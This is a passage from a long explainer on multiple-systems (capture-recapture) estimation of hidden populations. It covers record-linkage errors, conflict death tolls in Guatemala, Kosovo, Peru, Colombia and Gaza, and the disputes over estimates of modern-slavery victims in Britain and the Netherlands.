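If errors in one detail are unrelated to errors in the others, the ratios can be multiplied. A pair that agrees on every detail scores 90 × 30 × 16 × 35, or about 1.5 million. A pair that differs only in the month scores about 13,200, which means that this pattern is that many times as common among true matches as among other pairs.

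Even a high score can be inconclusive, because very few of the possible pairs are true matches. If two lists of 10,000 people have 2,000 in common, only one possible pair in 50,000 is a match. Dividing the scores by 50,000 gives odds of about 30 to 1 in favour of a match for the first pair and about 4 to 1 against for the second. The second pair is therefore probably two different people, even though they share a full name and a village. Analysts usually accept pairs above one threshold, reject those below another, and have people review the rest.

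The last step is to group the accepted pairs into individuals, which gets harder with more lists. Record A may match record B, and B may match C, even though the ages in A and C differ by 20 years. Joining every linked record could then merge a father with a son of the same name who died in the same attack. After grouping the records, the analyst must choose between conflicting ages or dates within each group. Dulce Rubio and colleagues warn that such choices can bias the later analysis.

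### What matching errors do to the total

With two lists, missed matches raise the estimate and false matches lower it. If one list has 1,000 names and the other has 800, with 200 people on both, the basic formula gives an estimate of 4,000.

| Matching errors | Overlap found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 4,000 |
| 20 matches missed | 180 | 4,444 |
| 60 matches missed | 140 | 5,714 |
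| 20 false matches | 220 | 3,636 |
| 60 false matches | 260 | 3,077 |
| 60 missed and 60 false | 200 | 4,000 |

If the analyst finds a share s of the true matches and adds false matches equal to a share f of the true matches, the estimate is the correct figure divided by s + f. The errors cancel only if missed and false matches are equally common. A strict threshold produces more missed matches and a loose one more false matches, so the choice of threshold can move the estimate by hundreds of people.

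Duplicates within a list also raise the estimate. If 100 of the 1,000 names on the first list are repeats, the list has only 900 people. If 180 of them are also among the 800 people on the second list, the correct total is 900 × 800 / 180 = 4,000, but an analyst who counts 1,000 gets 4,444.

With three lists, failing to link a person's records on two of them usually raises the estimate, but failing to recognise that someone is on all three can lower it, because the three-list formula multiplies by the number of people found on all three.

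Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty about which records refer to the same person. Dulce Rubio and colleagues state that their method, like most, assumes perfect linkage. They mention Mauricio Sadinle's linkage-averaging as a possible remedy. It repeats the population estimate for many plausible ways of grouping the records and includes the differences between the results in the reported uncertainty.

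### Guatemala, Kosovo, Peru and Colombia

The statistician Patrick Ball applied multiple-systems estimation to Guatemala's civil war for the country's truth commission, which reported in 1999. He used three lists, which came from the commission's own interviews, a project of the Catholic Church and a coalition of human rights groups. Ball estimated about 132,000 killings from 1978 to 1996, with a 95 percent interval from about 119,000 to 145,000. *Multiple Systems Estimation* (2013), an introduction from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Ball is director of research, gives the number of deaths missing from all three lists as about 85,000, which leaves about 47,000 on at least one. The commission's better-known figure of more than 200,000 dead and disappeared covers the whole war, from 1960 to 1996, and rests partly on other evidence.

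In 2002, Ball and colleagues published an estimate, based on the four lists already described, that 10,356 Kosovo Albanians were killed between March and June 1999. Ball presented it at the trial of Slobodan Milošević in The Hague. The estimate is far below the 16,941 that Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues obtained from the same lists, because the 2002 model left out some of the possible interactions between lists.

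The Kosovo Memory Book provides a rare check on these figures. The Humanitarian Law Center, based in Belgrade, and its partner in Kosovo investigated each death and disappearance and recorded the victims by name. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) report in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* that the book contains 13,517 deaths, only 281 of them from indirect causes. The book covers 1998 to 2000 and victims on all sides, so its total is not directly comparable with the estimate for three months of 1999. About 10,800 of the victims were Kosovo Albanians. Some of them died before March or after June 1999, so the estimate of 10,356 is probably slightly too high.

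The memory book is strong evidence against the estimate of 16,941 deaths in three months, because it records fewer deaths for the whole war. Even 12,942, the top of the range that Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues considered plausible, would leave only 575 deaths to cover the rest of the war and all Serb and Roma victims. Their estimate of 9,691, which treats two of the lists as independent, fits the book's count much better. These comparisons assume that the book is nearly complete, as Michael Spagat concluded in his 2014 evaluation, *A Triumph of Remembering*.

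In 2003, Peru's truth commission published its estimate of deaths in the war of 1980 to 2000 between the state and two guerrilla movements, Shining Path and a much smaller group. Ball, Jana Asher, David Sulmont and Daniel Manrique-Vallier used the commission's testimonies, the national ombudsman's records and a combined list from human rights organisations. HRDAG says the commission documented about 18,000 deaths and other organisations another 7,000. The estimated total was 69,280.

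In Colombia, the truth commission, the special court for crimes committed in the war and HRDAG combined 112 databases. In 2022 the commission reported 450,664 people killed between 1985 and 2018, and up to 800,000 after allowing for those on no list. Many records did not show whether a death was part of the war or an ordinary murder. The analysts used a statistical model to fill in this missing information, so even the lower figure is partly an estimate.

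| Conflict and period | Sources | Recorded | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1978–1996 | 3 | about 47,000 | about 132,000 | 119,000–145,000 |
| Kosovo, March–June 1999 | 4 | 4,400 | 10,356 | 9,002–12,122 |
| Peru, 1980–2000 | 3 | about 25,000 | 69,280 | 61,007–77,552 |
| Colombia, 1985–2018 | 112 | 450,664 | up to 800,000 | – |

In three of the four cases, more than half of the estimated deaths were not on any list. Coverage can be much worse in one region than nationwide. In Casanare, a department in eastern Colombia, HRDAG and its partners found that only about 40 percent of more than 2,000 disappearances were on any list.

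### Who killed more people in Peru?

The Peruvian study attributed 46 percent of the deaths to Shining Path and 30 percent to agents of the state. Many people had believed that the state had killed more people than Shining Path. The team had to estimate Shining Path's victims indirectly, because the ombudsman and the human rights organisations had mainly recorded abuses by soldiers and police. Few of Shining Path's victims were on their lists, and in many regions the lists overlapped too little to estimate the number of these victims separately. The team therefore estimated totals for several perpetrators combined and subtracted the estimate for the others to get the number killed by Shining Path.

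The economist Silvio Rendón objected to this subtraction in *Capturing correctly* (2019). Rendón directly estimated the deaths caused by each perpetrator and got a total of about 48,000, with the state responsible for a significantly larger share than Shining Path.

An example with invented numbers shows how subtraction can go wrong. Suppose the state and Shining Path each killed 10,000 people. The truth commission's list is more complete for Shining Path's victims, and the human rights groups' list is more complete for the state's.

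| Killed by | True number | Commission's list | Human rights groups' list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 10,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 450 |
| Shining Path | 10,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 90 |
| Either | 20,000 | 4,500 | 3,300 | 540 |

The basic formula gives the correct 10,000 for each group separately. For the two groups together it gives 4,500 × 3,300 / 540 = 27,500, because people likely to be on one list are unlikely to be on the other. Subtracting the state's 10,000 leaves 17,500 for Shining Path, which is 75 percent too high.

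The direct method can leave too little data for separate regional estimates. If the 90 people on both lists come from 50 regions, there are fewer than two per region on average. Combining the regions would avoid this problem but introduce a new bias if people in some regions were more likely to be on both lists. The example shows that Rendón's objection could matter, but not how large the error was, because the original study used three lists and allowed for dependence between them.

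Manrique-Vallier and Ball defended the commission's finding in *Reality and risk* (2019), and Rendón replied in *A truth commission did not tell the truth*. In another 2019 paper, Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont separated the original records into six lists and added a seventh, which the Peruvian government had published in 2006. As Dulce Rubio and colleagues note, the latent-class model they used can include victims whose records lack some of the information used to divide them into groups. The new analysis again found that Shining Path had killed more people than the state.

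The seventh list provides new overlaps, which makes this a better argument than a reanalysis of the old data would have been. But three of the four people who produced the 2003 estimate also co-wrote this paper. And, as already described, latent-class models with different groupings can fit the same lists and imply different totals.

Dulce Rubio and Kennedy revisited the Peruvian case in 2024 using their doubly robust method, which suits sparse overlaps because it does not require people in every possible combination of lists. Rendón's question remains in another form, because researchers still have to justify the method's identifying assumption for Shining Path's victims as well as the state's.

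### Three lists from Gaza

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used three lists to estimate deaths from injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. The first came from hospitals of the Palestinian Ministry of Health, and the second from an online form on which families and others could report deaths to the ministry. According to Stephanie Nolen's New York Times report, reprinted in the NZ Herald, the ministry opened the form on 1 January 2024, after the ordinary registration system had broken down. The researchers compiled the third by hand from obituaries on social media.

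After matching, the hospital list had 22,347 people, the online form 7,581 and the obituaries 3,190. Dulce Rubio and colleagues give the full set of counts. The digits in each capture history here stand for the hospital list, the form and the obituaries, in that order.

| Capture history | 111 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 100 | 010 | 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 197 | 1,929 | 1,173 | 351 | 19,048 | 5,104 | 1,469 |

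The three lists together contain 29,271 different people. The basic two-list formula gives about 79,700 deaths from the hospital list and the form, 52,000 from the hospital list and the obituaries, and 44,100 from the form and the obituaries. The lists therefore can't all be independent. The first figure is probably high because families had less need to fill in the form for someone a hospital had already registered. Families that wrote an obituary were perhaps also more likely to fill in the form, which would make the third figure too low.

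Four different assumptions, like those Jones and colleagues compared for drug users in England, fit these seven counts perfectly.

| Assumption | People on no list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Form and obituaries are independent among people not on the hospital list | 21,400 | 50,600 |
| Hospital list and obituaries are independent among people not on the form | 23,900 | 53,100 |
| No interaction of all three lists | 35,400 | 64,700 |
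| Hospital list and form are independent among people without an obituary | 50,400 | 79,700 |

Jamaluddine and colleagues filled in missing ages and dates statistically, fitted several models with different dependencies between the lists, and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths, with a 95 percent interval from 55,298 to 78,525.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues object to the averaging because models with different dependencies rest on different identifying assumptions, and at most one of them can be right. Ball told Nolen that a range from 47,457 to 88,332, covering the results of all the models, might have been more appropriate than a single figure. Spagat, who was not involved in the study, also thought the number was much more uncertain than the paper suggested, but took it as good evidence that the official count was too low.

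Matching errors add further uncertainty. The hospital list and the form include identity numbers, but the obituaries typically give only a name, an age, and a date or place of death. The table below applies the three-list formula to the counts above and shows how correcting small errors in matching the obituaries would change the total.

| Correction | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 64,700 |
| 100 people with only an obituary were also on the hospital list alone | 59,400 |
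| 100 matches between the hospital list and the obituaries were false | 71,000 |
| 20 people with only an obituary were also on both ministry lists | 68,100 |

Each correction involves at most 100 of the 3,190 obituaries but changes the total by thousands. Assuming perfect matching and no three-way interaction among the lists, the interval from chance alone would run from about 58,300 to 72,500.

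Some matches were probably missed, because an obituary without an age or date is harder to match. Of the 1,469 people known only from an obituary, 979 have no recorded age or month of death, while these details are complete for everyone whose obituary matched a ministry record. This difference doesn't prove that matches were missed, since the details in matched records may have come from the ministry.

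According to *Civilian Casualties*, a page by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, the original study found 1,721 of the 3,190 obituary names, or 54 percent, on the ministry's lists. Airwars had earlier found 75 percent of publicly reported names from the first three weeks of the war on the ministry's lists. The ministry may have recorded a smaller share of deaths as hospitals came under attack, but the two projects also collected and matched names differently.

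The Airwars records also show that victims of the same attack can be recorded or missed together. Airwars matched 17 of 18 named victims to ministry records after a strike on a family home in Gaza City, compared with 11 of 38 after a strike near a school in northern Gaza. Standard confidence intervals are calculated as if each death were recorded independently, so they are too narrow when a single event determines whether dozens of people are on a list.

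### The official count and the 2026 reanalysis

The official count for the same period was 37,877, according to *Gaza*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where Jamaluddine and colleagues worked. They put under-reporting at 41 percent of their estimate, which is 70 percent above the official count.

The official count includes some people who are on none of the three lists, because it includes people the ministry could not identify. The hospital list and the form together name only 27,802 people, so about 10,000 deaths in the official count have no named record in the data. If the total was 64,260, about 35,000 people were on none of the three lists, but the official count was only about 26,400 too low.

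The dead can't leave the population, but new deaths occurred throughout the study period. Someone killed in June 2024 had less time to appear on any list than someone killed in October 2023. If this made later deaths less likely to appear on each of the three lists, the overlap would come mostly from earlier deaths, and the basic formula would underestimate the total. Both analyses therefore took the month of death into account.

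The reanalysis by Dulce Rubio and colleagues gives 59,441 deaths, with an interval from 50,708 to 68,173. It assumes no three-way interaction between the lists among people of the same sex, age group and month of death. Using machine-learning predictions directly in the formula gave 65,294, and the doubly robust correction lowered this by about 5,900. The reanalysis's interval overlaps widely with the original estimate's, so chance could account for the entire difference between the two estimates.

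Two of the paper's comparisons are misleading. It puts the new estimate of 59,441 deaths about 10 percent below previous ones, but it is 7.5 percent below the earlier figure of 64,260. The paper also puts deaths about 26 percent above the official count of 37,877, but the new estimate is 57 percent above that count, which makes the official count 36 percent lower than the new estimate.

Even the lowest of the simple formula's four totals, 50,600, is a third above the official count of 37,877. Matching errors alone could explain this gap only if there were very many of them. With the ministry's two lists combined into one and the obituaries as the other, the same formula gives about 51,500 deaths. That estimate would fall to the official count only if the researchers had missed about 620 matches among the 1,469 people known only from obituaries. The researchers acknowledge that some of the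 people presumed dead might instead be missing or in Israeli prisons.

Political arguments about the official count are often about whether it is exaggerated. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* notes that recent studies have found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by the ministry. But the capture–recapture studies are not independent of the ministry, because it produced two of the three lists they use.

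### A household survey and its critics

Spagat and colleagues therefore estimated deaths without using the ministry's records. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households in 200 sampling areas. They listed everyone who had lived in each household on 6 October 2023, then asked what had happened to each person. Of 9,729 people, 393 had died violently. Weighting the sample to match Gaza's pre-war population gave an estimate of 75,200 violent deaths.

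The survey's estimate is higher than those from the three lists partly because it covers six more months. Its definition is also slightly different, as it counts people killed in or because of the fighting, while the three lists cover deaths from traumatic injury. It is therefore more informative to compare each estimate with the official count for the same period than to compare the totals.

| Study | End of period | Estimate (95 percent interval) | Official count | Official count is lower by |
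|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | 30 June 2024 | 64,260 (55,298–78,525) | 37,877 | 41% |
| Dulce Rubio and colleagues | 30 June 2024 | 59,441 (50,708–68,173) | 37,877 | 36% |
| Spagat and colleagues | 5 January 2025 | 75,200 (63,600–86,800) | 49,090 | 35% |
| The same survey without one team | 5 January 2025 | 64,100 (54,100–74,100) | 49,090 | 23% |

Spagat and colleagues regard the agreement between the survey and the original capture–recapture study as a rare validation of both methods. The agreement is useful evidence because the survey's errors have different causes from those of the three lists. However, the survey's estimate is less certain than its interval suggests, as the last row shows. One team of interviewers recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths, and removing its data lowers the estimate by about 11,000.

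In June 2026 the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin published a letter in the same journal arguing that the sample did not represent Gaza's population. *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* (Steigman, 2026) reports that they also raised the possibility that separated members of one family had reported the same death twice. *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (Eyal, 2026) reports that they found from location data that interviewers mostly visited homes along main roads and sometimes worked outside their assigned areas.

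In The Jewish Chronicle's *Why the Lancet study suggesting a far higher Gaza death toll is deeply flawed* (2026), Zlochin reports that the team that recorded the most deaths carried out about 8 percent of the interviews. The households it surveyed averaged 3.7 people, compared with 5.5 across Gaza, and only 28 percent of their members were children, compared with about half across Gaza. A second team recorded about twice the mortality of the remaining teams, in households averaging 2.8 people. Excluding both teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, which Zlochin says puts the official count within the survey's margin of error.

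The survey paper had already examined the first team. It reports that three of the team's sampling areas were in shelters that gave priority to families with casualties and five were in heavily attacked places. Interviews with a supervisor present showed no discrepancies with the others. In a reply that Zlochin quotes, the researchers add that the anomalies "were visible from early in the survey and actively discussed" and may reflect a "genuine spatial concentration of violence". They also point out that weighting adjusts for differences between the sample and the population.

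Zlochin answers that the first team consistently found more deaths than other teams working in the same areas. In one case it recorded deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away recorded none. The dispute had begun before the paper appeared. Spagat (2025) responded in Haaretz to DellaPergola's criticism of an earlier draft, calling the criticism "error-laden" and contradictory.

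Removing a team only because it recorded the most deaths would bias the estimate downwards, since some team must have the highest number even in a perfect survey. The unusual households are a better reason for doubt. Deaths during the war can't explain their small size, because the interviewers counted everyone who had lived there before it began. Shelters that favour bereaved families might explain the number of deaths, but they don't obviously explain the shortage of children. Weighting can correct the overall mix of ages and household sizes, but not a team's tendency to find households with more deaths than similar households.

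The paper's limitations mean that its estimate could be too low or too high. Interviewers could not reach the north of Gaza or Rafah, and plausible assumptions about mortality there would raise the estimate by 7 to 27 percent. The main estimate also treats all missing people, about 12,200, as alive, which could make it too low. It could be too high because respondents may have reported deaths outside their own households, although the interviewers' procedure was designed to prevent this.

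The survey's interviewers could not sample a household in which everyone had died, and Francesco Checchi, who co-wrote the capture–recapture study, told Nolen that deaths go uncounted when whole families die together and leave nobody to report them. Such victims could also be missing from all three lists, so the two methods could agree and still miss them.

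## Little overlap and many models: victims of modern slavery

In the Kosovo records, 1,182 of the 4,400 named victims, or 27 percent, were on more than one list. This much overlap is rare in records of modern slavery, a term for exploitation that people can't escape because of threats, violence or deception. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) compares five public data sets on victims of modern slavery. In the Australian data, 17 percent of people were on more than one list, compared with between 5 and 8 percent in the other four data sets. The estimates therefore depend on the few people who appear on several lists, who number a few hundred at most and sometimes about a dozen.

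### The British estimate of 2014

The best-known estimate, from Silverman (2014) in *Modern Slavery*, was part of the strategy behind the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015. Bernard Silverman was then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The National Crime Agency had identified 2,744 potential victims of human trafficking in 2013, using official referrals, its own intelligence, and answers to a request for information. Coverage was patchy, as only four non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had answered the request.

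Silverman sorted the cases by the kind of organisation that had reported them, and merged the police with the National Crime Agency because they are similar. This left five lists: local authorities (94 people), NGOs (567), police (1,169), other government bodies such as the Border Force (807) and the general public (336). Only 221 people were on more than one list, and seven of those were on three or more.

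The next table applies the basic two-list formula to each pair. The last column gives the odds ratio between the two lists in the model Silverman eventually chose.

| Pair of lists | People on both | Total from the basic formula | Odds ratio in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities, NGOs | 18 | 3,000 | 4.6 |
| Local authorities, police | 21 | 5,200 | 2.5 |
| NGOs, police | 68 | 9,700 | 1 (assumed) |
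| Police, government | 81 | 11,600 | 1 (assumed) |
| Local authorities, government | 5 | 15,200 | 1 (assumed) |
| NGOs, government | 25 | 18,300 | 0.58 |
| Government, public | 8 | 33,900 | 0.30 |
| Police, public | 11 | 35,700 | 0.29 |
| NGOs, public | 1 | 190,500 | 0.05 |
| Local authorities, public | 0 | infinite | 1 (assumed) |

The totals differ so much that the lists can't all be independent, and the estimate depends on which pairs the analyst treats as dependent. Silverman started with a log-linear model that treated the five lists as independent, then added dependence between one pair at a time. At each step, he chose the term that most improved Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a score that weighs a model's fit to the counts against its number of terms. When no further term improved the AIC, he dropped one that the data hardly determined, which left six of the ten possible terms.

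This model gives an estimate of about 8,570 people on no list and 11,313 in total, with a 95 percent interval for the total from 9,918 to 13,046. The government quoted this range as 10,000 to 13,000.

Silverman suggests reasons for the dependencies. Local authorities may refer people to NGOs and the police, especially children, whose referral needs no consent. Some NGOs are reluctant to share information with the authorities. Reports from the public often lack the details found in official referrals. These missing details suggest that some matches were missed, which would make the estimated total too high. Silverman calls the findings tentative.

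### The Netherlands and New Orleans

In the Netherlands, six lists recorded 8,234 victims between 2010 and 2015, about 430 of them on more than one list. Silverman applied the British method to these data in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* (2020) and got an estimate of 60,300. Merging the two smallest lists raised the estimate to 146,000, although the recorded victims were the same.

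Peter van der Heijden and Maarten Cruyff, who had worked on the original Dutch estimate of 42,000 victims over the six years, objected to the merger in the published discussion of Silverman's paper. One of the two lists came from labour inspectors and the other from shelters and treatment centres, so it was unclear what the combined list represented. They also thought it essential to use each victim's recorded sex, age, nationality and type of exploitation. When they did, some of the apparent dependencies between lists disappeared, and their models estimated 42,000 or 44,000 victims.

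These details don't guarantee a stable estimate. In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) compare two Dutch estimates for 2014. The first was 17,812, with an interval from 14,026 to 23,874. The second, which used the victims' characteristics and data from all six years, was 7,840, with an interval from 7,040 to 8,450. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one must be badly wrong.

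The American example is much smaller. Eight organisations in Greater New Orleans recorded 185 victims in 2016, of whom 13 were on more than one list. A model that treats all the lists as independent gives a total of about 1,000, with an interval from 700 to 1,700. When Silverman let the stepwise method add dependencies under its usual rule, the estimate rose to 3,400 and the interval had no upper limit.

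### What empty cells do to an estimate

A small invented example shows how an estimate can run to infinity. Suppose three lists name 80 people between them. One person is on all three, two are only on lists 1 and 2, one is only on lists 1 and 3, and one is only on lists 2 and 3. Another 30, 25 and 20 people are on a single list. The standard three-list formula, which assumes no three-way interaction, gives the number missed as

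n₀₀₀ = 1 × 30 × 25 × 20 / (2 × 1 × 1) = 7,500

Changing the record of a single person can change this completely.

| Change to the counts | People missed |
|---|---|
| None | 7,500 |
| A second person is on all three lists | 15,000 |
| A second person is on lists 1 and 3 only | 3,750 |
| Nobody is on lists 1 and 3 only | infinite |
| Nobody is on all three lists | 0 |

Larger studies have the same problem. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2019) reports that trafficking data normally include pairs of lists with nobody in common, and that analysts often have no information about why. *Common methodological challenges encountered with multiple systems estimation studies* (Vincent, Sharifi Far and Papathomas, 2020) describes some possible reasons. Two charities may offer similar services, so that nobody needs both, or one may accept only women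 and the other only men. The lists may also be so short that they have nobody in common just by chance. An analyst who knew the reason would choose a different model in each case.

In a log-linear model, the interaction term for a pair of lists with no overlap tends to minus infinity, because that makes the expected overlap zero. Ordinary software stops at some large negative number and may report misleading estimates. The theory that justifies AIC also fails here.

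When two lists have nobody in common, the model also has fewer counts to estimate from. In the six-list version of the British records, local authorities shared nobody with either the public or the National Crime Agency. Once a model sets both overlaps to zero, 24 of the 63 observable counts are zero by definition, which leaves 39 for estimating the other 20 terms. Some patterns of empty cells make a finite estimate of the total impossible, and others allow several sets of values to fit equally well.

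### Choosing or averaging models

With five lists, there are 1,024 ways to choose which pairs depend on each other. Silverman fitted a model for each to the British data and compared the models by AIC and by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra terms more heavily. The ten models with the best AIC all gave totals below 17,000.

The results under BIC were less reassuring. The model with the best BIC was in a group with much larger estimated totals, which the software's default chart leaves out as outliers. Among the models the chart did show, the best had an estimated total of 12,262, and the models around it had similar totals.

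Bayesian model averaging combines the estimates from many models, weighting each model by how well it fits the counts and how plausible it seemed beforehand. Silverman tried a version that averages 822 models of the British data. The resulting distribution had two peaks, so its median of 23,000 was a poor summary. The Dutch results had a similar second peak, which contained about a third of the probability, but only when Silverman allowed totals above the usual limit of roughly ten times the recorded number.

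Silverman himself proposes starting with a prior that pulls every dependence between two lists towards zero, then dropping the dependencies that lack clear support and refitting the model. The table gives estimates for Britain by several methods, with and without the reports from the public.

| Method | All five lists | Without the public's list |
|---|---|---|
| All lists independent | 13,400 (12,000–15,200) | 10,700 (9,500–12,100) |
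| Stepwise choice by AIC | 11,300 (9,900–13,100) | 11,000 (9,600–12,800) |
| Bayesian model averaging | 23,000 (10,400–33,300) | 11,400 (9,500–13,500) |
| Latent classes | 22,000 (15,100–35,200) | 12,000 (10,100–14,500) |
| Silverman's 2020 method | 13,200 (11,700–15,100) | 11,800 (10,400–13,700) |

The methods give similar estimates when the public's list is left out. Many of the public's reports lacked the detail needed for reliable matching, which is a good reason to exclude them. But the public may also find victims whom no official body would meet, and excluding their reports would then miss part of the victim population. The agreement in the last column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every method there uses the same 2,428 people and the same record linkage.

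### Two repairs for sparse counts

Chan, Silverman and Vincent wrote a program called SparseMSE for data with empty overlaps. It starts with a model that treats the lists as independent, then adds the most statistically significant dependence at each step. Before accepting a model, it checks that a finite estimate exists and that only one set of parameter values fits best. If two lists share nobody, it sets their expected overlap to zero instead of searching for a parameter estimate that heads toward minus infinity. It calculates the confidence interval by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data, so the interval reflects uncertainty about which model to choose.

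The user still has to decide how significant a dependence must be to be included in the model. Binette and Steorts found that a threshold of 0.02 gave an interval from about 10,000 to 15,000 for the British data, while a slightly stricter one gave 10,000 to 30,000. They also added the recorded victims one by one in random order and recalculated the estimate as they went. With a few cases more or fewer than the actual number, the interval widened to 4 to 12 times the number of recorded victims, or roughly 11,000 to 33,000. They concluded that the narrow interval was probably a fluke.

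Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2025), in *Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation*, address a different problem, the tendency of small counts to make estimates too high on average. Chapman's correction solves it for two lists by adding one to the overlap. Zult and colleagues extend the idea to any number of lists. For three lists and the standard model, the number missed becomes

n₀₀₀ = n₁₁₁n₁₀₀n₀₁₀n₀₀₁ / [(n₁₁₀ + 1)(n₁₀₁ + 1)(n₀₁₁ + 1)]

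In the invented example, this lowers the estimate from 7,500 to 1,250. If nobody is on lists 1 and 3 only, it gives 2,500 instead of infinity. The estimate is still zero if nobody is on all three lists.

Simpler models need smaller corrections. If only lists 1 and 2 depend on each other, for instance, the analyst can treat them as one list and add one to its overlap with list 3. Zult and colleagues give a general rule for which counts to raise and by how much. In their simulations, the corrected estimates had hardly any bias and varied less than those from other corrections. They haven't applied the method to trafficking, but they did apply it to homeless people in the Netherlands, where its results were notably different from those of the usual method. The method removes a bias that arises even when the model is right, so it can't fix errors caused by choosing the wrong dependencies.

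### The dispute over the British figure

Whitehead and colleagues argued that the British interval was far too narrow. Stepwise selection leaves out a dependence between two lists unless the data clearly support it, and the interval is then calculated as if the lists were known to be independent. With so little overlap, a real dependence can easily go unnoticed. When Whitehead and colleagues included dependences between all ten pairs of lists, the estimate hardly changed, at 11,233, but the interval ran from 6,155 to 20,761.

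They then created 10,000 artificial data sets from a model with all ten dependencies, in which the true number of people on no list was 8,432. A second set of simulations also included three-list interactions, which the British model excludes, and had a true number of 648.

| People on no list | Method | Average estimate | 95 percent intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,432 | All pairs included | 8,807 | 94.4% |
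| 8,432 | Stepwise choice | 12,193 | 39.1% |
| 648 | All pairs included | 9,664 | 2.0% |
| 648 | Stepwise choice | 12,782 | 0% |

The first two rows are strong evidence against the published interval, because their analyses keep the British model's assumption about three-way interactions and test only how it selects pairs. The last two rows show how badly the method could fail, but they don't show that it did fail. Whitehead and colleagues could fit the model that produced the figure of 648 only after replacing empty cells with 0.1, and its interval ran from 7 to 61,629.

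They also tried choosing the model in the opposite direction, starting with all the two-way and three-way interactions and removing those that AIC did not support. Both directions are standard practice, but this one gave a total of 5,552, with an interval from 4,407 to 7,485 that lies entirely below Silverman's.

Whitehead and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for modern slavery and suggested tracking the number of recorded victims instead. That number also has a serious weakness, because it rises when the police search harder, even if slavery is declining. Whitehead and colleagues reply that readers can easily see this limitation, while a multiple-systems estimate may give them false confidence.

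*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) was a reply from researchers who worked on the British and Dutch estimates. They recommended exploring other capture–recapture models, including ones for open populations and for people with unequal chances of being recorded. Each side then published another response. Binette and Steorts note that epidemiologists had almost exactly the same argument in 1999, when Cormack wrote that the data did not justify many published estimates.

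The other models may suit the problem better, but they require estimating more parameters from the same few overlaps. In the discussion of Silverman's 2020 paper, Britain's Office for National Statistics said it did not intend to estimate the number of victims by multiple-systems estimation or by a survey, and planned to publish indicators such as criminal proceedings.

### Tests in which the answer is known

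Nobody knows the true number of victims, but the number of people on any one list is known, so analysts can test the methods by estimating that number from the other lists. For example, British local authorities recorded 94 people, of whom 40 were also on other lists. An analyst can hide the remaining 54 and estimate the total of 94 from how the other lists overlap among those 40. Binette and Steorts did this for 11 lists from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia, and excluded one list with no overlap from the averages.

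| Method | Typical error | 95 percent intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|---|
| SparseMSE | 16% too low | 90% |
| All lists independent | 25% too low | 88% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 29% too low | 80% |
| Latent classes | 41% too low | 60% |

Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, but the crude assumption of independence worked about as well as the more elaborate methods. The test was also easier than the real task, because everyone in it was already known to at least one organisation.

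Binette and Steorts derived a formula for the error that arises when some people are harder to find than others. Suppose a person's chance of being recorded is the same for every list but varies between people, with an average of about 9 percent and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Binette and Steorts say that estimates from three lists would then be about half the true number, although their formula gives a shortfall of only about 36 percent. They also found that using six lists instead of three hardly reduces the error if the share of people on no list stays the same.

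In *Evaluating tools for capture-recapture model selection*, Wesson, Jewell and colleagues (2022) tested the selection tools on simulated populations of 1,000 people with three lists. They had already seen AIC fail on real records of people with diagnosed HIV in Alameda County, California. There, a model that assumed independent lists estimated a total of 5,943 people. The AIC score kept improving as they added terms, but the model with the best score estimated 11 billion people.

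The simulations covered five situations, each run 500 times. AIC worked well in three of them: when the lists were independent, when one list referred people to another, and when half the population had no chance of being on two of the lists. The result could still be correct in this last case because the third list sampled everyone at random.

In the fourth situation, being on list 1 greatly raised the chance of being on list 3, and being on both lists 1 and 2 made it almost certain, so some overlaps were nearly empty. AIC chose the same bad model in 93 percent of the simulations, with an average error of 9.7 billion people. Two other models gave nearly correct totals, but AIC rarely chose them.

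The fifth situation resembles modern slavery most closely, because all three lists were short and two of them tended to include the same people. AIC picked the right model only about half the time, and most of its intervals had no upper limit. SparseMSE's intervals contained the true total in less than a third of the simulations, and those from Bayesian averaging never did. The sample coverage approach gave the best results. It estimates how much of the population the lists cover from the share of recorded people who are on at least two lists.

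Wesson and colleagues recommend running several methods and comparing the results. A large disagreement between the results is a useful warning, as it was in the British data with all five lists.

### Who counts as a victim

Even a perfect method would need all the lists to be drawn from the same population. Suppose a city has 1,000 victims of sexual exploitation and 1,000 victims of forced labour. A charity that helps only the first group knows 200 of them. Labour inspectors have recorded 200 victims of forced labour and 20 of sexual exploitation. If the charity knows a fifth of those 20, the lists share four people, and the basic formula gives 200 × 220 / 4 = 11,000 victims instead of the true 2,000.

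Real lists cover different kinds of victims. In their comment on Silverman's 2020 paper, Binette and Steorts point out that five of the New Orleans lists covered victims of sex trafficking, while only one covered victims of labour trafficking and one covered people who had suffered both. James Jackson, who also worked on the critique of the British estimate, adds that the public may notice exploited workers at a car wash but not those who grow cannabis indoors. Such lists would have little overlap, and a model could wrongly estimate a huge hidden population as a result.

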